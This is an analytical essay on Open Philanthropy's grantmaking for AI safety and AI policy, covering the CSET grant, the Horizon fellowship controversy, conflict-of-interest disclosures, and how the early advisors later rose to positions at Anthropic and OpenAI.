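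In September 2026 Christiano joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that now controls OpenAI. His reasons resemble Open Philanthropy's in 2017. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 15 percent risk that people would catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI within three years. He thought OpenAI could significantly reduce that risk if it responded well, and he wanted to help.

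Christiano was more careful than Open Philanthropy had been to avoid lending OpenAI his reputation. He wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify from outside. He also advises the US government centre that evaluates advanced AI models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in that role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

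## AI policy grants under Helen Toner and Luke Muehlhauser

Open Philanthropy spent little on AI policy until January 2019, when it gave Georgetown University $55 million, nearly twice what it had given OpenAI, to start a think tank. Muehlhauser investigated the grant. Toner, who had handled some of the earlier policy grants, joined the think tank's founding team.

### Why policy work grew slowly

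Karnofsky wanted policy research from the beginning. In Open Philanthropy's case for the cause, published in May 2016, he hoped that institutions with strong policy expertise would work through different scenarios for transformative AI, asking how governments, companies and researchers should respond to each and what early signs to look for. He thought nearer questions, such as the misuse of surveillance and drones, could be a starting point.

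He was also afraid of doing harm. Publicity about the dangers could lead to crude media coverage, which could lead to regulation that came too early or made things worse. He believed that publicity had already distorted coverage to some degree. This is a good reason to be more careful with policy than with technical research, because poor policy advice can end up in a law, while a poor paper on reward hacking mostly wastes the funder's money.

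Dewey gave another reason in his 2017 talk, where he distinguished strategic risks from misalignment risks. Strategic risks come from how governments, companies and other powerful actors respond to the prospect of transformative AI. They might race one another, start a conflict before a rival gets too far ahead, or use the technology to benefit themselves in ways that harm everyone else. Misalignment risks are those that alignment research tries to reduce. Racing can increase them, because it leaves developers less time and money for safety.

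Dewey thought machine-learning departments already had people with the skills for alignment research, so a funder could pay professors and students to work on it. Strategy required some knowledge of geopolitics, the history of technology and machine learning, and he knew of no academic field that combined them. He said Open Philanthropy was not sure where to find people for strategy work, and called its efforts so far "pretty scattered and experimental".

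Dewey cited the question of how widely laboratories should share their work as an example of why strategy needed full-time specialists. Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had once disagreed about it. He thought a quick analysis could not settle the question, and that people had to work out in detail how different scenarios would unfold.

Open Philanthropy made a few small policy grants in 2016, the year of its first large technical grant to a university. One went to Robin Hanson, an economist who had told its staff why he doubted a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Another went to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, for preliminary work by Peter Eckersley, whom Open Philanthropy chose for his background in technology policy and advocacy.

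### Toner's grants in 2017

Toner investigated two grants in 2017, one to the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and one to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The table lists them with four other policy grants from 2016 to 2018.

| Awarded | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Electronic Frontier Foundation, for Peter Eckersley | $199,000 | Preliminary work on policy questions |
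| May 2017 | UCLA School of Law, for Edward Parson and Richard Re | $1,536,222 | Two research fellows for three years, papers and workshops |
| August 2017 | CNAS, for Richard Danzig | $260,000 | A manuscript, a workshop and about four speeches |
| 2017 | Yale, for Allan Dafoe | $299,320 | Research on the global politics of advanced AI |
| 2018 | Oxford, for Dafoe at FHI | About $430,000 | Continuing the same research |
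| 2018 | CNAS, for Danzig | $400,352 | Taking his ideas to officials in the US and abroad |

Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* explains what the largest of these grants was for, but not why Toner chose these two law professors or how she would judge the results. Those omissions make it one of the hardest grants to assess.

The reasons for the CNAS grant are clearer. Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had already drafted a manuscript on the risks new technologies posed for the US government. Open Philanthropy said it broadly agreed with many of his concerns, for example that national security officials should think more about accidents with increasingly sophisticated technology. It also thought his experience made him particularly well suited to tell them this.

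Open Philanthropy reported when it renewed the grant that the manuscript had become *Technology Roulette*. Danzig argued that officials concentrate too much on having better technology than their rivals. Superiority does not prevent accidents or what he called emergent effects, which appear only when the parts of a system interact. His example was the First World War, which he saw as an emergent result of how countries had adapted to new technology.

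Open Philanthropy cited *Technology Roulette* in 2019 to support the Georgetown grant, and disclosed in a footnote that it had funded outreach about the report. Danzig had drafted his argument before he received the money, which means Open Philanthropy did not pay him to adopt it. But it picked him largely because it agreed with him, so the report is weak evidence that security experts in general shared Open Philanthropy's view.

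Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale. The first grant helped him hire two research assistants, and Open Philanthropy also paid for his move to FHI in Oxford, where he did part of the work. Beckstead, who had once worked at FHI, investigated the Open Philanthropy grant that followed in 2018.

The three grants from 2017 came to about $2.1 million, roughly 5 percent of the $40 million or so that Open Philanthropy gave that year to reduce risks from AI, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*. Muehlhauser later guessed that 35 to 90 percent of the OpenAI grant had also supported work on AI governance. If so, OpenAI received $10.5 million to $27 million for governance, at least five times as much as the three outside projects combined. That seems high for a laboratory that spent so much on computing and technical research, and Muehlhauser stressed that his figures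 were rough.

### The Georgetown centre

Muehlhauser (2019) announced the new think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. CSET planned to advise the US government and others on technology and security, starting with AI. The $55 million was to last five years and was nearly 18 times the total of the six grants in the table.

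Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* justifies spending so much by arguing that governments would probably want to act on AI more often as it improved, and that the right action would depend on details nobody could foresee in 2019. Good advisors already in place would therefore be valuable whatever happened. Open Philanthropy thought this was the best chance it would have for some time to provide them.

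Open Philanthropy's case for funding CSET also depended heavily on Jason Matheny, the center's first director. Matheny had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research organisation, worked in global health, and co-founded the nonprofit New Harvest. Open Philanthropy believed he was unusually alert to the risks of new technology and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. It thought he combined these qualities with government experience "to a unique degree".

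Open Philanthropy had several conversations about Matheny's reputation with unnamed leaders in defence, intelligence and policy, who had the kind of experience its own staff lacked. But it described these conversations as effectively reference checks, and a good reference for Matheny does not show whether a new think tank was worth $55 million or might do harm.

Toner became CSET's director of strategy. She had left Open Philanthropy before the grant and moved to Beijing, where she studied Chinese AI as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. Open Philanthropy's description of the founding team listed seven people, including Toner, a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology, and a former chief judge of a military appeals court. It disclosed Toner's old job but mentioned no other tie between Open Philanthropy's staff and CSET, and did not discuss whether her presence created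 a conflict of interest. As a former employee, she could not approve the grant, but Muehlhauser was judging a team that included his former colleague.

Open Philanthropy still worried about premature regulation, as Karnofsky had in 2016. It acknowledged that CSET might prompt such regulation by drawing attention to AI and security, and that the risks were so poorly understood that useful advice might not yet be possible. It was reassured mainly by its belief that CSET shared its caution.

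Open Philanthropy also said it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He left for a post in the Biden White House, but Open Philanthropy remained CSET's largest donor. It added $8 million in January 2021, when it still listed him as director, and $38.92 million that August, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. Together with the founding grant, these grants totaled about $102 million.

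Other funders also contributed, though much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a $2 million grant in November 2019 for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. By the time of the 2021 increase, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. Toner later spent two years on OpenAI's board, and CSET now lists her as its executive director.

### How Muehlhauser chose grants

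Muehlhauser came to policy as a generalist. Coefficient Giving's page on him, *Luke Muehlhauser*, lists social science, animal consciousness and forecasting among the subjects he investigated after he arrived from MIRI in 2015. He reviewed AI forecasts and then, in 2017, published a long report on which beings deserve moral concern. He is now managing director for AI governance and international policy.

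Muehlhauser explained his approach in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written around the end of 2020. His model of success was a report by Ash Carter and others on the danger of loose nuclear weapons, which two foundations paid for in 1991 as the Soviet Union collapsed. Carter presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then helped draft the law they introduced. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the example to show how much a funder could achieve by paying experts to inform lawmakers, not to suggest that AI posed a similar danger or needed similar controls.

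Such successes are hard to plan, because it is often unclear which policies would help. Stricter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser called this problem "sign uncertainty", meaning that a funder does not know whether achieving a goal would do good or harm.

He illustrated the cost with two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first has a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit:

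(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.

The second has the same chance of success, but also a 20 percent chance of doing equally great harm:

(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

The second grant is twice as likely to help as to harm, but each unit of expected benefit costs twice as much. If the chance of harm rose to 40 percent, the expected benefit would be zero. Hits-based giving can therefore succeed with many grants that achieve nothing, but with far fewer that backfire. Muehlhauser had encountered this problem more often in governance than in technical research.

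He responded by favouring training and careers for capable people, better advice for governments and companies, and research into which goals were worth pursuing. He also supported a few specific goals that he had come to think would help, such as better methods for ensuring that advanced AI systems are safe. He had no fixed list of these goals because his views were still changing.

This is a sensible way to avoid backing the wrong law, but it shifts some of the uncertainty to what people will do with the funder's support. Well-informed officials can use their knowledge to race more effectively, and people whose careers a funder supports will eventually recommend policies of their own. The funder then needs to ask whether the people it chose would notice if its assumptions were wrong.

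### Who received the money

Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. He estimated that 22 of them supported AI governance almost exclusively. Most of these went to people and institutions outside effective altruism, including the Wilson Center, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Stanford's centre for international security, the World Economic Forum and the consultancy WestExec. Open Philanthropy also gave CNAS $116,744 in 2020 for work by Paul Scharre on AI and security.

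The familiar organizations mostly received grants for which he put the governance share below 35 percent. There were 11 such grants, and 10 went to FHI, the Future of Life Institute and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism.

The policy grants reached a wider range of professions than the technical grants. They went to lawyers, political scientists and former officials, while the technical grants went mainly to machine-learning researchers and MIRI's mathematicians. Another Open Philanthropy grant funded a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on how to prevent military AI from causing an accidental conflict. Open Philanthropy later widened the network further by giving $636,000 to the Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former British prime minister.

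The grants look less varied when weighted by size. CSET's founding grant was far larger than the others, and Open Philanthropy had chosen CSET's director partly because he shared the funder's values. It had chosen Danzig, a former navy secretary, because he shared its concerns. Danzig knows things that a machine-learning researcher does not, but he is unlikely to challenge the funder's main assumptions if it selected him for agreeing with them. Hanson is a better example of a known critic receiving money, though his disagreement was about how suddenly AI would advance, and his grant was early and isolated.

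Muehlhauser did not require grantees to care about transformative AI or share his views. He was willing to fund work on ordinary, immediate problems if he thought it had a decent chance of improving the long-term outcome.

### Extreme risks and present harms

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit whose founders had first run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy. Fortune (2023) called the influence covert. Open Philanthropy had publicised the programme under its own name, and Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* puts the 2022 group's cost at $2,869,940, but someone who met a fellow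 in a senator's office would not necessarily have known who paid the fellow's salary.

Critics told Politico that the network was steering Washington towards speculative disasters and away from harms that AI was already causing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, cited existing problems with bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the talk of catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He feared that Congress would deal with AI once and then lose interest, leaving present harms unaddressed if it spent that time on distant risks.

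The charge is broadly right about Open Philanthropy's priorities, which Karnofsky had stated openly in 2016. He expected to concentrate on misuse and catastrophic accidents rather than problems such as lost jobs and rising inequality. He thought those problems would probably develop slowly enough for society to respond, would do less damage at worst, and already received somewhat more attention. But he was comparing uses of one funder's money, while the critics worried about the combined effect on Congress.

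Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that it funded many groups that did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. The list of grantees supports him, but this only partly answers the critics, because Muehlhauser chose even those groups' projects for their likely effect on transformative AI. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said his programme pursued no particular policies and did not select fellows for their belief in long-term risks. A 2022 description of the fellowship was more ambiguous. It invited candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

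A spokesman for RAND, a think tank Matheny now led, argued that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. RAND had an interest in saying so, because Open Philanthropy had given it more than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. A spokeswoman for CSET said the center chose its own projects and that some of its researchers emphasised present harms.

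Congress did not lose interest as quickly as Venkatasubramanian feared. Toner testified about AI to a House subcommittee in May 2025 and to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. But hearings don't necessarily lead to laws, and two appearances by someone from this network are weak evidence of how much time Congress gave to bias or privacy. A better test would be to compare the AI bills and hearings of offices that had Horizon fellows with those of similar offices that did not.

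Later criticism also came from the right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traced Horizon's ties to the movement and discussed export controls on advanced chips, which effective altruists and national security hawks both tend to support. The network backed these controls, which many people favour for reasons unrelated to a distant catastrophe.

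The division between present and speculative harms has also become less clear since 2023. In 2026 Toner wrote in Fortune about an AI-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an attack is both a present harm and an example of the accidents with sophisticated technology that Danzig had wanted officials to prepare for.

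## Criticism of the network and the replies to it

In Open Philanthropy's May 2016 case for making AI a priority, Karnofsky listed his reservations. One was that an "echo chamber" might be distorting his thinking, because his closest technical advisors and the effective altruism community reinforced his belief that the cause mattered. He wrote that this still concerned him, although he had explained earlier why he did not consider it fatal.

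In the same post he counted his connections as an advantage, even though they might distort Open Philanthropy's work. He thought it was well placed to do that work because his staff knew many of the people who had thought most about the risks, and could usually reach leading AI researchers through one or two acquaintances.

### Why Karnofsky accepted the risk

The earlier explanation is almost certainly Open Philanthropy's essay on hits-based giving, published the month before. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

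1. A few enormous successes account for most of the good a funder does.
2. The best ideas often look wrong to most people, so the most helpful advisors on an issue will tend to be people who already see it the same way.
3. Some of those people will be friends of the staff.
4. A rule that stopped friends from giving advice or asking for money could therefore cost the funder some of its biggest successes.

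Karnofsky conceded that close ties would be a major problem for a funder that wanted the grants with the best evidence. He thought the harm was less clear for a funder hoping for a few very large successes. His historical examples included Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill on the advice of the campaigner Margaret Sanger. He acknowledged that such examples may mislead, because people forget the failures.

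A hits-based funder depends more on unbiased judgment than the argument implies. Karnofsky's example was a $1 million grant with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. If friends' enthusiasm makes a 2 percent chance look like 10 percent, the grant prevents 100 deaths on average instead of 500, and the mistake will be hard to detect from the results. The chance that ten such grants would all fail is about 35 percent (0.9^10) if the estimate was right and about 82 percent (0.98^10) if it was five times too high, so ten failures in a row are only 2.3 times as likely under the bad estimate. A charity that hands out malaria nets would discover a fivefold error much sooner.

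The fourth step also leaves out an option. A funder can listen to its friends and let someone without ties make the decision.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy started a project that dealt with the problem more directly. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalled joining a new team that investigated the beliefs behind its priorities. Someone summed up these beliefs as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful person who trusted neither the staff nor the advisors could follow it and either accept it or point out the error. Its model was GiveWell's published analysis of malaria nets. The team expected few people to read its reports that closely but thought it healthy that somebody could.

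This was an improvement on 2016, when Karnofsky admitted that outsiders could hardly check his forecast without trusted advisors of their own. But the team was only starting up around the time Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $55 million, and by then the OpenAI grant was almost two years old.

### Whether shared assumptions narrowed the funding

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it had little reason to exaggerate his criticism.

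Interpretability was Olah's speciality, and Open Philanthropy suggested it to its early fellows, so the complaint also applies to the original advisors. It is harder to show that grantmakers caused the surge. Students may find the subject interesting, and Hendrycks leads an organisation with its own priorities. Transformer also reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some interpretability work, which suggests that at least one large laboratory chooses its research independently of grantmakers.

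In a forum thread about what Open Philanthropy should improve, one critic listed technical organisations that had recently received substantial funding, all in the San Francisco Bay Area, and concluded that close ties to its staff seemed almost necessary to get a grant. Someone replied that the list covered only some of the large grants. Another participant said that people who worry about AI tend to move to Berkeley because their colleagues are there, and then meet the grantmakers at work and at parties. On this account, the friendships come from working in the field and did not necessarily lead to the grants.

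Under either account, many grantees would be friends of the staff, so counting friends cannot show which account is right. A better test would be to have people with no ties to anyone involved rate old proposals with the names removed. If the funded proposals from friends scored worse than those from strangers, the critic would have a strong case.

A network can also stay closed for a practical reason, even without favouritism. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his own team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew, because he had to check a stranger from scratch. Good applicants from outside the network then lose out because nobody has time to vet them, and this will happen more often when a funder has fewer people to do the vetting.

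### How few people made technical grants after Dewey

In *New roles on my team* (2023), Ajeya Cotra described who had run Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme since it began. Some of her dates are approximate.

| Period | Who handled the technical grants |
|---|---|
| From 2015 | Dewey led the programme; Catherine Olsson had joined him by about 2019 |
| By 2020 or 2021 | Beckstead led it and managed Dewey, Olsson and, for half her time, Asya Bergal |
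| After Beckstead, Dewey and Olsson left in 2021 | Nobody led it; Karnofsky handled the larger grants and Bergal the smaller ones |
| Late 2022 to October 2023 | Cotra, the only person working mainly on technical grants |
| From October 2023 | Cotra and Max Nadeau |

Cotra spent her first months on emergency grants to groups that had lost their funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. In October 2023 the teams for AI governance and biosecurity had five people each. Her team had not yet found time to invite applications or meet professors who might take up safety research. She thought a good team would also review what its large grants had produced, and said hers was nowhere near that standard.

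To outsiders, this would be hard to distinguish from favouritism. Researchers who had never met the staff had no form to fill in, and the staff were too busy to look for them. Favaloro, who later set up a second team for technical grants, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back too much, partly because Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire people with the right technical skills.

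He added that when the staff looked for what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent grants were ready to make. If so, a larger staff would not have found many more right away. But the staff judged excellence by their own standards, and a researcher nobody has encouraged is unlikely to have a proposal ready.

The staff shortage can explain why the programme remained so dependent on existing contacts after 2021, but it explains little about the early grants. Dewey was working on AI full-time in 2016 and could spend 100 hours on MIRI's agenda alone. The shortage also didn't reduce the total amount granted. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022 and a similar amount in the first ten months of 2023. That was considerably more per year than in the several years before, when it had more staff for the work.

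A shortage of staff depends partly on whom an organisation is willing to hire. One forum writer reviewed the AI safety teams at Open Philanthropy and four other funders and found only a few people who had made grants anywhere outside effective altruism. Experienced grantmakers from a science foundation would have needed to learn about alignment, but would have brought their own contacts.

### Whether researchers tried to please the funder

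Michael Levine (2018), in *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly*, admitted that Open Philanthropy heard little criticism by default and that its staff worried about making mistakes that others could see but would not mention. After a program officer suggested an activity, grantees occasionally submitted a major proposal for it, even when they had good reasons to think it was a bad idea.

Levine described several remedies. Program officers were to criticise their own work first, talk to people who were too powerful or too blunt to care what a funder thought, and ask grantees what they would complain about at the water cooler. They were also to say when a suggestion was only a passing thought. Open Philanthropy also sent grantees a periodic survey they could answer anonymously.

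The survey is the most useful of these, since the others rely on grantees trusting someone who controls their income. But it only reached people who had received money, so it would have missed researchers who changed topic before applying or never applied.

Some early technical grants illustrate this incentive. Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan's proposal included a section on how it met the funder's priorities, and Bengio's chance of renewal depended partly on what the advisors thought of his research. Neither fact shows that the research got worse. A funder trying to build a field also wants researchers to adjust their work somewhat.

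More recently, the academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe cheerfully explained why their colleagues were taking up mechanistic interpretability. Transformer quoted them: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

Two critics of research on existential risk reported that some colleagues tried to stop them from publishing a paper, largely for fear of offending important funders, although many effective altruists who read it helped them improve it. They did not say that any funder had threatened anyone. People who depend on a few donors may censor themselves without being threatened, and a funder can't easily correct a fear it hasn't been told about.

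More funders would help, because a researcher with a second source of money is freer to disagree with the first. In *Update on Partnerships with External Donors*, Karnofsky (2018) wrote that Open Philanthropy hoped in the long run to work with many donors besides Tuna and Moskovitz. Its staff later called heavy reliance on Good Ventures a structural risk. But new donors reduce that risk only if they form their own opinions, and some take Open Philanthropy's advice.

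### The end of public disclosures

In August 2017, five months after it disclosed Karnofsky's ties to people at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* still requires investigators to tell decision-makers about relevant relationships before a grant goes ahead. It also removed most of the old disclosures from its website, but kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand the basic case for a grant.

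Open Philanthropy explained that some disclosures seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees unnecessarily. This is a reasonable concern, especially for a grantee's employee who never asked to appear on a funder's website. But Open Philanthropy could have withheld names and still told readers, for example, that the investigator was a close friend of someone senior at the grantee organisation.

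The change made it much harder for outsiders to check whether grants to friends were larger than others or more likely to be renewed. On August 12, 2017, riceissa (2017), a GitHub user, posted a table of Open Philanthropy's grants with a column for whether each had a disclosure. Anyone could make the comparison with a complete table like this, but nobody outside could keep one up to date once the disclosures stopped.

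Open Philanthropy's conflict of interest rules later became stricter. Under the later policy, each investigator keeps a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and others who might come up in their work, and updates it at least once a year. Open Philanthropy's lawyers, in consultation with its leaders, decide how the investigator must handle each serious conflict, which may mean telling the other approvers, accepting an independent review or withdrawing from the investigation.

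This answers much of the criticism of the 2016 safeguards, because investigators no longer decide for themselves how much their friendships matter. It also provides the option missing from Karnofsky's argument, in which a friend can still propose a good idea but somebody else judges it. But the required steps depend partly on whether a suitable alternative reviewer is available. For about a year the technical programme had only one person, so any independent reviewer would have had to come from another team or from outside.

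Open Philanthropy told readers less about Dewey's relationship with Beckstead in 2021 than it had in 2015, when it said that the two were friends and former colleagues. In May 2021 it recommended $175,000 for Dewey to summarise alignment research and help junior researchers find ways to contribute. It identified him as its former program officer and named Beckstead as the investigator, but did not mention that Beckstead had managed him. Cotra revealed this in a footnote two years later.

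Dewey was well qualified, and Beckstead knew his work better than almost anyone. Open Philanthropy may also have asked someone else to review the grant. In 2022 it gave Dewey another $175,000, partly for a website explaining how AI could endanger the world. Outsiders could not tell whether Open Philanthropy would have made either grant to an equally qualified stranger.

### Later careers and the power of the network

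By late 2026, several of the people who advised on the early grants or made them held important positions in AI.

| Person | Later positions |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Co-founder of Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021; founded the Alignment Research Center; senior technical advisor at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation; joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 |
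| Jacob Steinhardt | Led safety research at Berkeley, with money from Open Philanthropy from 2019 |
| Nick Beckstead | Led Open Philanthropy's technical programme until he left in 2021 |
| Daniel Dewey | Left Open Philanthropy in 2021; worked on alignment with its grants |
| Holden Karnofsky | Left Open Philanthropy in April 2024; joined Anthropic in January 2025 |

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, lists Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president. inter.capital named Olah as one of the co-founders who lead Anthropic's technical work. Fortune reported that Anthropic hired Karnofsky to help with safety strategy without announcing it. Carlsmith, who had come to lead the team meant to let distrustful outsiders check Open Philanthropy's reasoning, followed Karnofsky to Anthropic in November 2025.

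Critics object that the same circle also supplied people to supervise the laboratories. Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold the company to its public mission. Its first five trustees were Christiano, Matheny (the founding director of the Georgetown centre), a former chief of staff of Open Philanthropy, a former managing director of GiveWell, and the head of a charity to which Open Philanthropy had given over $100 million. One forum commenter was surprised to see Open Philanthropy's network take all the powerful roles. Muehlhauser, who ran the policy grants, also sat on Anthropic's board for a time.

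How much this mattered depends on how much power the trustees had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. More independent trustees would face the same limit. Two of the founders, Amodei and Olah, had been advisors to Open Philanthropy, so the network's influence over Anthropic comes at least as much from them as from the trustees.

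The usual defence is that few people understand both advanced AI and its dangers, so excluding everyone with connections would leave supervision to people who know less. Christiano's appointment partly supports this. The OpenAI Foundation praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, although he had once led alignment research at OpenAI. When he joined, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, which suggests that he did not want to protect OpenAI's managers.

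But a director can be independent of a company's managers and still share his old colleagues' assumptions. Christiano may press OpenAI hard about the risk of losing control of AI and miss a danger that his circle has studied little. He also has limited power, because he has no vote on the board of the company that the foundation controls.

The network has not acted as a bloc. Amodei and Olah left OpenAI and built a competitor, and Toner voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive. Its members have also disagreed about MIRI, OpenAI and whether to build advanced AI at all.

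### What success says about the early grants

Karnofsky chose his advisors when they were junior, and some of them rose to the top of the field. This is good evidence that he could recognise talent, because he had named all four as advisors by September 2016, before anyone knew how their careers would turn out.

Amodei's rise is much weaker evidence about whether the grants were wise. He was already working at OpenAI when it received the $30 million, and an able researcher in a booming field had a good chance of becoming important whether or not Karnofsky's board seat was worth the price. If his rise was about equally likely either way, it isn't evidence for or against the grant.

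Open Philanthropy also helped create some of the success. It paid for Steinhardt's research and Dewey's later work, and its grant to OpenAI gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, which Toner later took over. Treating such positions as proof of good judgment would be partly circular, since a funder with enough money can make the people it trusts more prominent.

Influence can also do harm. The success of Anthropic's founders counts in favour of the people who backed their ideas early if the company has made the development of AI safer, but against them if it has mainly intensified the race among laboratories. Muehlhauser warned that a funder making policy grants may not know whether reaching a goal would help or hurt, and his warning applies to careers as well.

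A better test would be to compare each grant's results with what Open Philanthropy expected. The staff sometimes published predictions with probabilities, such as a 50 percent chance that Russell's centre at Berkeley would meet certain targets within two years. Vipul Naik, who wrote about several of the early grants on Facebook, paid Issa Rice to copy the predictions to PredictionBook, a website for recording forecasts. People who distrust the network can use these predictions to check how often the staff were right, although the Berkeley prediction depended partly on whether one of the advisors thought well of the centre.
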